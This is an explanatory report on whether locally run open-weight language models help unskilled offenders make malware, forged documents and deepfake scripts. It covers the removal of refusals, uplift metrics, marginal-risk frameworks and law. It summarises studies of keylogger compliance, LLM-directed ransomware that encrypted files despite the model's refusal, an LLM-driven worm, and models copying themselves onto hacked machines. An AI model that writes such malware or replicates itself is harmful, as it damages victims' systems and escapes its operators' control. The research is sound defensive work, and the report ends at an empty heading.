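# Malware, forged documents and deepfake scripts from locally run language models: what the models can produce and how much they help unskilled offenders

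## Running a language model on one's own computer

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Alibaba, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have all released such models. The developer cannot see or stop what someone does with a copy on a private computer. Most of that use is ordinary, but some people want malware, forged documents or scripts for fake phone calls, and researchers have tried to find out how much a downloaded model helps them. The answer matters most for unskilled offenders, who already had search engines and ready-made criminal tools before these models existed.

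### Weights and refusals

A language model takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time, each time picking a likely next fragment based on all the text so far. The model's weights, also called parameters, determine which fragments are likely. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an American public-radio report, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training gradually adjusts billions of weights until the model's output resembles the text it learned from. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and a free program that can read it has a working copy of the model.

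The term "open-weight" implies less than "open source", whose standard definition requires an account of the model's training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with that account. Its absence matters to a scientist who wants to rebuild a model, but hardly affects someone who only wants to use one.

Training on large collections of text gives a language model knowledge and fluency, but does not particularly teach it to refuse requests. Developers train it to do that afterwards, by having people show it which requests to decline. Refusal is therefore a learned behavior, and the model makes mistakes in both directions. WYSU describes harmful requests that get through and users who complain that a chatbot has turned down innocent ones.

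### What a provider controls and a download gives away

Most people use hosted language models, which run on a provider's servers, so the provider handles both the request and the answer. A local model runs on the user's own machine and needs no internet connection. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range of access, from systems that never leave the company to full release of weights, data and code. Many people also use open-weight models through a provider instead of running them themselves. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers, had open weights. Those providers can still log and filter requests or cut off a user's access, as with any hosted model.

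*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) give overlapping lists of measures a provider can take against misuse. Most of these measures require users to reach the model through the provider.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account checks and usage limits | The provider can ask who a customer is and cap what each one does | Gone; there is no account |
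| Monitoring | The provider can look for patterns of abuse and investigate them | Gone; no record reaches the developer |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate software blocks harmful ones | Optional; the user can leave it off |
| Bans | The provider closes the account | Gone; the licence may forbid misuse, but the developer has nothing to cut off |
| Fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who choose to install them |
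| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off or restores an older version | Can stop some new downloads; existing copies go on working |
| Refusals | Part of the model | Still there at first, but removable |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Limits what the model knows | Survives in part |

A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

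A model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses them after it is downloaded, but people who have the weights can remove this behavior. Casper and colleagues expect that technical countermeasures can at most make removing it laborious.

Filtering the training text, the last row of the table, is more promising because a model cannot pass on what it never learned. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and another in which a version of the technique failed on gpt-oss. They leave open whether it can work where harmful and useful abilities are closely intertwined, as in hacking, which attackers and defenders both need to understand. Forgery and fraud look harder still, because a convincing payslip or phone script draws on ordinary bookkeeping and conversation, and a developer who removed those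 from the training text would be left with a model that could do little.

People have also used popular hosted chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence, according to WYSU. But a provider that misses abuse at first may still find it in its logs. When someone runs a model locally, the developer has no logs to search, which hampers both research and enforcement. Nobody can count how many people ask locally run models for malware, so the evidence has to come from laboratory tests, trials with volunteers and what investigators find afterwards.

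*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that open models face more cautious limits than closed ones in testing before release, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open models.

### What fits on a home computer

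The main obstacle to running a downloaded model is memory, since the computer has to hold the model's weights while it works. The amount needed is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes. At the usual precision of 16 bits, a weight takes two bytes, so Google's Gemma 4 12B, with 12 billion weights, should need about 24 gigabytes. Google's own figure, which includes overhead, is 26.7 gigabytes. Storing each weight in 4 bits reduces this to 6.7 gigabytes but usually lowers quality somewhat. These figures cover only loading the model, and long documents need more memory. An ordinary computer can still be enough. Android Authority's *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (2026) reports that Google is aiming the model at consumer laptops with at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

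The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the strongest open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, but these open models are much larger than the compressed Gemma. Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, has about 2.8 trillion weights. The chip maker AMD (2026) gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, more than 230 times Gemma's, and ran it across eight server processors with about 309 gigabytes of memory each.

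Small models are generally weaker. Mozilla compared the best scores at each level of hardware on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below it.

A model's size is only a rough guide to its strength, however, and that guide goes out of date quickly. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights and runs in 18 gigabytes of memory. It is fast because it uses only 3 billion of those weights for any one fragment of text. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives its score on the index as 25, the highest of any model with fewer than 150 billion weights. Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights, scored 26. Its release, reported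 in Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), came only five weeks before that of Qwen4-35B-A3B.

A shortage of memory does not entirely rule out running a large model. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, described a demonstration in which a 1.5-terabyte model ran slowly on a machine using 25 gigabytes of memory.

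Developers do not always publish their largest models. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, though it had released those of earlier Qwen flagships. Less than three weeks later, the company released the small Qwen4 model to everyone.

Someone who has no server can rent one. In *Kimi K3*, the rental firm Vast.ai offers machines that can run the model of that name on demand. Renting falls between running a model at home and using a hosted one. The renter brings the weights and chooses the software, so the developer has no more control than over a copy on a laptop. But the renter is a paying customer of the company that owns the machine. That company can switch the machine off, though it may not look at what the renter is running.

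Tse and colleagues think that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors, because serving such a model takes both computing power and technical expertise. Renting hardware provides the computing power but not the expertise. An unskilled person working alone is therefore more likely to have a model the size of Gemma or the small Qwen, unless someone more capable sets up the bigger model for them. Test results from the largest open models can easily overstate the capabilities available to such a person.

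### Why people run models themselves

The most common arguments for local use are that some organisations hold data that must not leave the premises and that some places have no reliable internet connection, not that it avoids oversight. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who use a phone to check their cassava plants for disease, even out of network range, because the model runs on the phone. It also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Neither example is a chatbot that could write malware, but the same case for control over one's own model applies to chatbots.

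Cost is a less clear-cut reason to run a model locally. The user pays no fee per request but has to pay for the hardware and electricity. In the developer survey that Mozilla reports, high infrastructure or computing costs were the most frequent complaint, at 27%.

Researchers have a stronger reason to run models locally, because some work on how models function inside requires the weights, which hosted services do not provide. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the dangers, point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. Tse and colleagues describe security teams that run open models on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities and respond to break-ins without depending on a handful of providers. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told WYSU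 that even models modified so that they no longer refuse requests can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals.

A restriction on open weights would also affect all of these people. Justifying one therefore requires showing that downloaded models let offenders do more harm than they could otherwise, not just that the models can produce something harmful.

### What a text model contributes to each kind of material

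Of the three products, malware is the only one that a text model can produce in full, because a program is text. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, expects open-weight models to help attackers write, correct and adapt malicious code, which would reduce the skill they need. This expectation is based on the information and code that models can produce. Experiments are needed to establish whether beginners end up with working malware, which would still have to reach a victim's computer before it did any damage.

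A language model does a smaller part of the work in forging a document. It can write the text, such as the wording of an official letter or plausible entries for a payslip, in whatever language the forger needs. The forger needs image software for the layout, photograph, stamp and signature. Gemma 4 and Kimi K3 both accept images as input, but they respond in text.

A deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a person's voice or face, also comes from a separate program. The text model writes the deepfake script, which is what the imitated person appears to say. De Gregorio expects language models to make deepfake calls, fake profiles and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) easier to produce in bulk and to tailor to a particular victim. But much of a deepfake call's effect may come from the familiar voice, and it is hard to tell from a script alone how much the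 words add.

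## What uplift means and what it is compared with

To measure how much a model helped someone produce a script, a program or a forged letter, researchers have to compare what people achieve with the model to what they would have achieved without it. The improvement is the uplift, and the result without the model is the baseline. The same model can look dangerous or irrelevant depending on which baseline researchers choose.

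### Calculating uplift

Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed at a task with the model, and p₀ the share who succeed with the baseline. Uplift can mean the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio because it has no units and so can be compared between tasks scored in different ways.

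If nobody succeeds without the model, p₀ is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has enabled someone to do a harmful task they could not do before. In a small study, this could easily be a false alarm. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of twenty will contain nobody who succeeds about 36% of the time.

A large ratio can also go with a small gain, as these invented numbers show:

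| | Hard task | Easier task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeed with the baseline | 0.1% | 40% |
| Succeed with the model | 0.5% | 60% |
| Ratio | 5 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 0.4 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Extra successes if 10,000 people try | 40 | 2,000 |

The model makes people five times as likely to succeed at the hard task, but 99.5% of them still fail. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to plan studies around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. The easier task could never reach that ratio, because 40% of people already succeed at it, which limits the ratio to 2.5.

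The number of people who try matters as much as either measure, and the model may change that number too. Suppose 10,000 people attempt the hard task without the model and 10 succeed. If the model's release leads another 20,000 people to try and raises each person's chance of success fivefold, successes rise to 150, a fifteenfold increase.

Successes also differ in how much damage they do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the expected yearly harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying four quantities:

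harm = number of offenders × attempts per offender per year × chance of success × damage per success

They applied this to nine types of attack and found that no single quantity accounted for most of the increase across all nine. They rightly call their results illustrative, because human experts gave estimates for only one type of attack and the rest came from language models playing the part of experts. Where both gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm, in some cases more than ten times larger.

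*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines "uplift" as the change in expected harm, so the figure depends on how many attempts people make. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other meanings: the research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next. An uplift figure therefore means little unless its source states which model people used, who they were, what counted as success and what the comparison was.

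Researchers also disagree about how strong the statistical evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, to guard against effects that are not real. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the usual 0.05 because they think missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They also want a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters. To meet their two requirements, a study would need nearly 5,000 people in each group to detect the invented gain on the hard task, and about 160 in each group for the easier one.

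### Skill, volume and concealment

A model can add skill, so that an offender completes a task they would otherwise have failed. It can also add speed or volume for someone who could already do the work. Volume can rise even as the quality of the work falls. Suppose a fraudster writes ten emails a day and 2% of them succeed, which is one victim every five days. With a model, the fraudster sends 500 a day, but these are less carefully written and only 1% succeed, which is five victims a day. In a study that scored single emails, the model would appear to have halved the fraudster's success, even though the number of victims per day had risen twenty-five-fold.

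Murray and colleagues count the choice of target separately, since a model might let someone attack larger or better-defended victims. An offender who switches to such targets may do far more damage even without succeeding more often than before.

Running the model locally can also help offenders conceal their activity, regardless of the quality of the output. De Gregorio points out that investigators struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model because there are no provider logs to search. A laboratory trial that counts completed tasks cannot measure this benefit, because its volunteers are not trying to avoid the police. The benefit is also limited, since a local model hides the offender's requests but does not remove traces on the victim's computer or in bank records. In Murray and colleagues' study, the simulated experts gave the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure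 as reasons why AI would not greatly increase the number of attempts per offender. Those reasons are plausible, but they came from language models and need checking against what real offenders do.

### Three baselines for a locally run model

The most obvious comparison is with search engines and ready-made tools. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the control group everything its members would normally have, including web search, because otherwise the baseline is artificially low and the model looks more useful than it is. For malware, the baseline includes free security-testing software that anyone can download. This comparison shows what language models have added to what offenders already had.

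Measuring what publishing the weights has added requires a comparison with hosted models, since a novice may be able to use one instead. The comparison should be with hosted models as offenders find them, including their refusals and account bans. Getting round the refusals takes time, and *An Example Safety Case* acknowledges that this may take longer than the model's help would save. But some people succeed, so a comparison that assumed perfect safeguards would exaggerate what the local model adds.

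The remaining alternative is to pay a criminal. De Gregorio notes that phishing kits and ransomware platforms, which offenders can buy or rent, had already made cybercrime much more accessible to people with little skill. A buyer needs money, a contact and some confidence that the seller will deliver. A local model may save money for someone who has all of these without improving the result, but a hired service is not a realistic baseline for a teenager with no contacts. The test conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend do not include a hired service, and a university could hardly commission a crime to test one.

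In the following invented example, 35% of a group of novices succeed at the same task with a local model:

| Baseline | Succeed with the baseline | Difference made by the local model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine and ready-made tools | 10% | +25 points | 3.5 |
| Hosted model, after refusals and bans | 33% | +2 points | 1.06 |
| Hired criminal service | 70% | −35 points | 0.5 |

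All three rows could be correct, so a newspaper could report that the model more than triples novices' success while its developer replies that it adds almost nothing to what is already available.

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it compared the model with open and closed models that people could already use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company put more emphasis than in previous releases on what the model would add to existing technology, because it could do little once the weights were out. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and other leading open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated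 score of human experts. Compared with its rivals, gpt-oss therefore added roughly nothing. A test of the model alone cannot show how much it would add for a layperson with a search engine.

Other developers' baselines vary. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies that thirteen AI organisations had published by October 2025. Amazon's policy mentions internet search as a comparison, while Microsoft's includes existing open-weight models in its baseline. At least six of the thirteen policies refer in some way to competitors' models.

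Publishing a model may help offenders even if an equally capable one already exists. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which it would not: offenders must know about the existing, riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt that these conditions always hold. For example, moving from a hosted model to an open one can be hard, and models with different strengths may be more useful together.

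### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the most influential attempt to systematize such comparisons. It defines marginal risk as the additional risk that open models create beyond that of closed models or older technology, and it breaks the assessment of any particular misuse into six steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar test, under which a model creates heightened marginal risk if it is more effective than existing tools.

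1. Identify the threat. The analyst specifies the crime, how offenders would commit it, who they are and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a government agency work differently.
2. Establish the existing risk. People sent fraudulent emails long before open-weight models appeared, and the analyst needs to know how much harm those emails already did.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal. Spam filters stop many fraudulent emails, and laws punish some of the people who send them.
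4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If a model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, it adds little. If a filter catches fraudulent emails whoever or whatever wrote them, it will also catch many of the model's. The analyst looks for harms that are new or that existing defences cannot handle.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. They may be able to use the same models, for instance to find and repair flaws in software.
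6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded that those studies did not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk to society, not that the studies were wrong. They argue that some of the disagreement in the field arises because researchers have examined different steps and made different assumptions about the others.

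Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They made this judgement in early 2024, when models were much weaker, and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused documented harm. They warn that malware is a different threat from the search for flaws and needs its own analysis.

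The framework does not determine whether a developer should release a model. It does not weigh the risks against the benefits, and it cannot assess dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### When the baseline rises

A test that compares a new model with existing technology becomes easier to pass as that technology improves. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises novices' success rate by no more than 3 percentage points over the best model already available. Ten successive releases that each add 2 points would all pass, yet together they could raise the rate from 10% to 30%. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog that stays in the pot while the water slowly heats up. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can get a large increase past such a test by splitting it into smaller ones, and that the total rises faster when several developers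 do this at once.

The objection is stronger for open weights because an open release raises the baseline permanently, whereas withdrawing a dangerous hosted model lowers it again. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore argues that developers must not decide whether to release a model openly by comparing it with their own earlier open releases.

A change in the baseline can also make an open model more harmful after its release. Suppose an open model at release gives offenders nothing they cannot get from a hosted one, but a year later the hosted model's provider tightens its safeguards. The open model now gives offenders something they can no longer get elsewhere, even though its weights have not changed. This is one reason a comparison at release does not establish how much harm a model could eventually do, as Tse and colleagues point out.

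Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that it measures what withholding a model would achieve. If offenders already have an equally capable model, withholding another deprives researchers and businesses of its benefits and may do little to hinder crime. The risks of successive models also don't simply add up, because someone who already has one capable model usually gains less from a similar second one. The forum post's author similarly conceded to a commenter that adding up developers' risks is too simple when one of them could cause the same disaster anyway.

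The reply is a good argument against judging a model as if no others existed, but it does not justify letting the total risk rise without limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* offers a partial remedy. It recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, or with the riskiest models now available. It also recommends that they prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. In the regulator's example, a baseline fixed at the start would have shown the whole 20-point increase.

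Older industries often set firmer limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. European transport regulation uses a relative standard, but it forbids new systems from adding any risk to the existing state of the art, so small increases cannot accumulate. An absolute limit like aviation's for AI-assisted crime would require a reliable estimate of the total risk, which Williams and colleagues consider harder to measure than a difference in risk. Even the difference between open and closed models remains unclear, according to Casper and colleagues.

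### The case that local models increase crime

The argument that locally run models will lead unskilled people to commit more of a given crime depends on five premises:

1. The model is able to produce the necessary material.
2. It will comply when an offender asks for it.
3. A novice can run the model and make use of its output.
4. The result is better than what the novice could already get.
5. Making the material was what had been holding the crime back.

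All five premises have to be true of the same model, the same kind of person and the same crime. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Even if a premise is false, local models might still do harm by helping skilled offenders work faster.

Capability tests can show whether a model is able to produce the material, provided that testers check that a program runs or that a forged document passes the inspection it would face in practice. De Gregorio reports that DeepSeek R1 scored over 90% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, and acknowledges that such tests have limitations. Choosing the right answers from a list doesn't show that a model can write working malware. Testers should also use a model that a novice's computer can run.

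Testers can check whether a model complies by counting how often it refuses. Even if the original version refuses often, a novice may find a modified version that complies, so evidence about how easily novices can get one would help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that hosting sites can hinder casual offenders, but not determined ones, by taking down dangerous models.

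Testing whether a novice can use the model requires trials with people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone, to find out whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on its answers. If researchers give volunteers a model that is already installed and working, the trial does not show whether the volunteers could have set it up themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that researchers cannot recruit terrorists and have to guess which of their characteristics matter. Employees of AI companies are easier to recruit but may be more technically skilled than many offenders. For ethical reasons, researchers usually have to set a harmless substitute task, and success at it may not predict success at the crime.

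The same trials can show whether the local model improves on what novices already had, if one comparison group uses a search engine and ordinary tools and another uses a hosted model. The search-engine group must not secretly use a chatbot, because that would make the local model look less useful. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations of open-weight models still lack such systematic comparisons. When a trial finds no significant difference, researchers must also show that it was large enough to rule out a gain that would matter. An offender who mainly wants to avoid a provider's logs might choose the local model even if its output were no better.

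Laboratory tests cannot establish which obstacles limit a crime. For biological attacks, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier and that stronger safeguards may lie at later stages. Fraud might similarly depend more on moving the stolen money than on writing a convincing message. Court records and interviews with offenders could show where attempts usually fail. If most fail after the malware, document or script is ready, improving that material will not increase the crime much unless the model also helps with the later stages or lets offenders make many more attempts. Crime figures from before and after a model's release would be more direct evidence, but they also change with reporting habits and enforcement, and police seldom record whether an offender used a language model, let alone where it was running.

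## Malicious code

Malware is software written to act against the owner of the computer it runs on, without that person's consent. Most kinds of malware are named for what they do to the victim, although worms are named for how they spread. A single program often combines several kinds.

| Kind | What happens to the victim |
| --- | --- |
| Ransomware | An offender makes files unreadable or steals them, then demands money |
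| Information stealer | Saved passwords and bank details go to the offender |
| Keylogger | The program records what the victim types |
| Backdoor or remote-access tool | The offender can return and control the computer |
| Wiper | Data disappears, with no offer to restore it |
| Cryptocurrency miner | The computer slows down while it earns money for someone else |
| Worm | The program copies itself to other computers and may do any of the above |

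*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) traces ransomware back to a program from 1989. Victims with good backups could ignore the early versions, but newer groups also steal a copy of the files and threaten to publish it. Worms can do damage on a much larger scale. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage later that year. Both exploited a flaw that had been patched months earlier, on systems where the patch had not been installed.

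### When making malware is a crime

Using malware on someone else's computer is a crime in most countries. Whether making or keeping it is also a crime depends on the country and on the person's intent. The main treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention. Articles 2 to 5 require member countries to punish people who break into computers, intercept private data, damage data or seriously hinder a system. Article 6, on the "misuse of devices", extends this to preparing for those crimes.

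Article 6 applies to a program only if it was designed or adapted primarily for one of those offences and the accused intends it to be used for one. Countries must then punish making, selling, importing or distributing the program. They must also punish possessing it with the same intent, although they may require that the person had several such items. But a country may opt out of all these duties except the duty to punish trade in passwords and access codes. In a country that has opted out and has no stricter law of its own, only using the malware is a crime.

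Security testing is difficult to legislate for because companies pay testers to break into their networks, using software that may do exactly what an intruder's does. The Convention exempts authorised testing. But if a thief downloads the same software, the first condition may not be met, because its developers wrote it for testers. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 avoids this gap. Section 3A covers any program that someone makes, supplies or obtains in order to commit a computer misuse offence, whatever the program's original purpose. It also covers supplying a program in the belief that it is likely to be used for such an offence, which is a risk for people who publish testing tools. Under German law, the purpose of the program itself matters. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that section 202c of the Criminal Code does not cover a dual-use tool merely because it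 is suited to crime.

These rules make no exception for code written by a language model. Someone who uses a local model to write a keylogger to spy on a colleague has produced malware in the Convention's sense. The model's developer has not, because a general-purpose model is not designed primarily for computer crime. The Convention's article on attempts leaves out Article 6, so countries need not punish a person who tries to make malware and fails.

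### Local and hosted models given the same requests

How often people fail depends partly on whether the model refuses their requests. *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*, by Çetin, Birinci and colleagues at Sabancı University in Turkey and the University of Kent, compared how local and hosted models respond. In August 2024, the researchers sent eleven requests for a keylogger to six systems, ten times each. Two were open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, each tested through both its website and its API, the interface programmers use.

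| System | Complied, out of 110 | Gave a legal or ethical warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B (open-weight) | 110 | 29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (open-weight) | 109 | 87 |
| GPT-4o, website | 101 | 93 |
| GPT-4o, API | 82 | 95 |
| Gemini, website | 64 | 59 |
| Gemini, API | 0 | 0 |

The open-weight models almost never refused, but GPT-4o also complied 92% of the time through its website, so switching to a local model would have done little to help a novice avoid refusals. The gap was much larger for Gemini, but its compliance rate of zero is hard to interpret because its API sometimes returned an error instead of an answer. Mixtral complied in 109 of 110 answers and gave a warning in 87.

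The programs were poor. About 94% of the complying answers contained code to capture keystrokes, but fewer than 10% contained code to send them to an offender. An automatic checker that scores code from 0 to 10 gave the programs an average of 1.4. Averages for the two open-weight models ranged from about 0.5 to 1.7, while GPT-4o reached 3.1 on one group of requests. A low score does not mean that a program fails, because the checker penalises untidiness as well as errors. Having the right components does not show that a program works either, and the researchers did not judge the programs by running them against a protected computer.

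These models are more than two years old, so the results are best treated as historical. But newer models do not write every kind of malware well. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) reports that open-weight models, used as published, were not accurate enough to write working malware in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of PowerShell in the models' training data.

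Very small models can now succeed at narrower tasks. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested seven open models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion weights on two tasks that malware might perform after a break-in, listing the contents of folders and creating a backdoor. In its best configuration, the largest model almost always produced at least one working program in five tries, in both programming languages tested. A model of that size could run on a phone. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had formulated the task, and a novice would not have that help.

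### The New York ransomware experiment

Writing a program on request is only part of an attack. Raz and colleagues at New York University tested whether a language model could direct ransomware on a victim's machine without human involvement. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, in simulations of a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They planted ten sensitive files among harmless ones on each machine.

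| Step | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the planted files, sensitive and harmless | 98% | 98% |
| Recognised the sensitive ones | 63% | 69% |
| Stole, encrypted or destroyed the files it had chosen | 90% | 96% |
| Followed the encryption standard, when the encryption code ran | 1 of 8 runs | Every run |

Both models also wrote a usable ransom note in every run. They were worst at recognising sensitive files on the industrial controller, where the smaller model found 38% of them and the larger one 48%. The larger model often refused to handle private data, but in one run the researchers examined closely, the attack still encrypted nine of the ten files after such a refusal. A refusal at one step therefore gives limited protection if the attack can continue without that step.

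The difference in encryption matters for unskilled offenders. Hortea and colleagues describe both models as needing server-class hardware, which makes them unrealistic for malware that has to carry its own model. But an offender could run the model on a separate computer. The smaller model, which usually got the encryption wrong, takes up only about 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and fits on a good home computer. An offender could have worked around most of its errors, but a few would have left the encryption weak or prevented even an offender who had been paid to restore the files from recovering them.

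The experiment by Raz and colleagues does not show that people who have never written malware could launch such attacks, although the researchers expect that they could. The researchers, not the models, built the program that tied the steps together, and no novices took part. The test also began with that program already on the victim's machine, and did not cover infection, spreading to other machines, evading security software, or negotiating and collecting a ransom.

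The security firm ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, then learned two days later that it was a university prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The university team had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site without clearly marking where it came from, and it did not work outside the laboratory, according to iTnews's *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. A year later, TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reported the discovery of malware that queries four AI services before selecting its next action. AI-powered malware is therefore no longer confined to university research, but when it depends on hosted services, their providers may be able to block it.

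### The Toronto worm

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the flaws they exploit stops it. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, asked whether a worm could instead run a language model on computers it had already taken over and use it to work out a different attack for each machine.

The experiment ran fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. The model was an unaltered open-weight release from 2025 that fitted on one server graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and copied itself to 20.4, or 62%.

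Single attempts to gain administrator access were much less reliable. Only 44% succeeded, and about two thirds of the failures came from badly formed attack code. But the worm could keep trying, and each new copy could make attempts too. A model's training date is also a poor guide to which flaws it can exploit. The worm attacked three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended and, given public information about those flaws, succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

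The network was unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could be reached from every other, and none was protected by antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, which would give defenders far more time than WannaCry did. It also made no effort to hide. An attacker starting with one suitable computer might have been slower still, because the researchers supplied a shared pool of processors in the main runs. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

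Skilled people also contributed a great deal. Guan and colleagues found that small models perform much better inside software that supplies them with relevant information and ready-made tools. They built that software and have withheld its details, so a novice who downloads the same model doesn't get it. The university's announcement, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, describes what the work could mean for highly skilled hackers. If someone published comparable software, it would remove much of this obstacle by giving novices the expertise built into it.

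In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared open and hosted models on a similar task, which was to break into test machines and install a working copy of an AI system there. One open-weight model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% of attempts, the same rate as OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.4. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, and the older Opus 4 in 6%. A larger open model succeeded in only 6% to 19% of attempts, so size was again a poor predictor of success.

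### What a novice could already obtain

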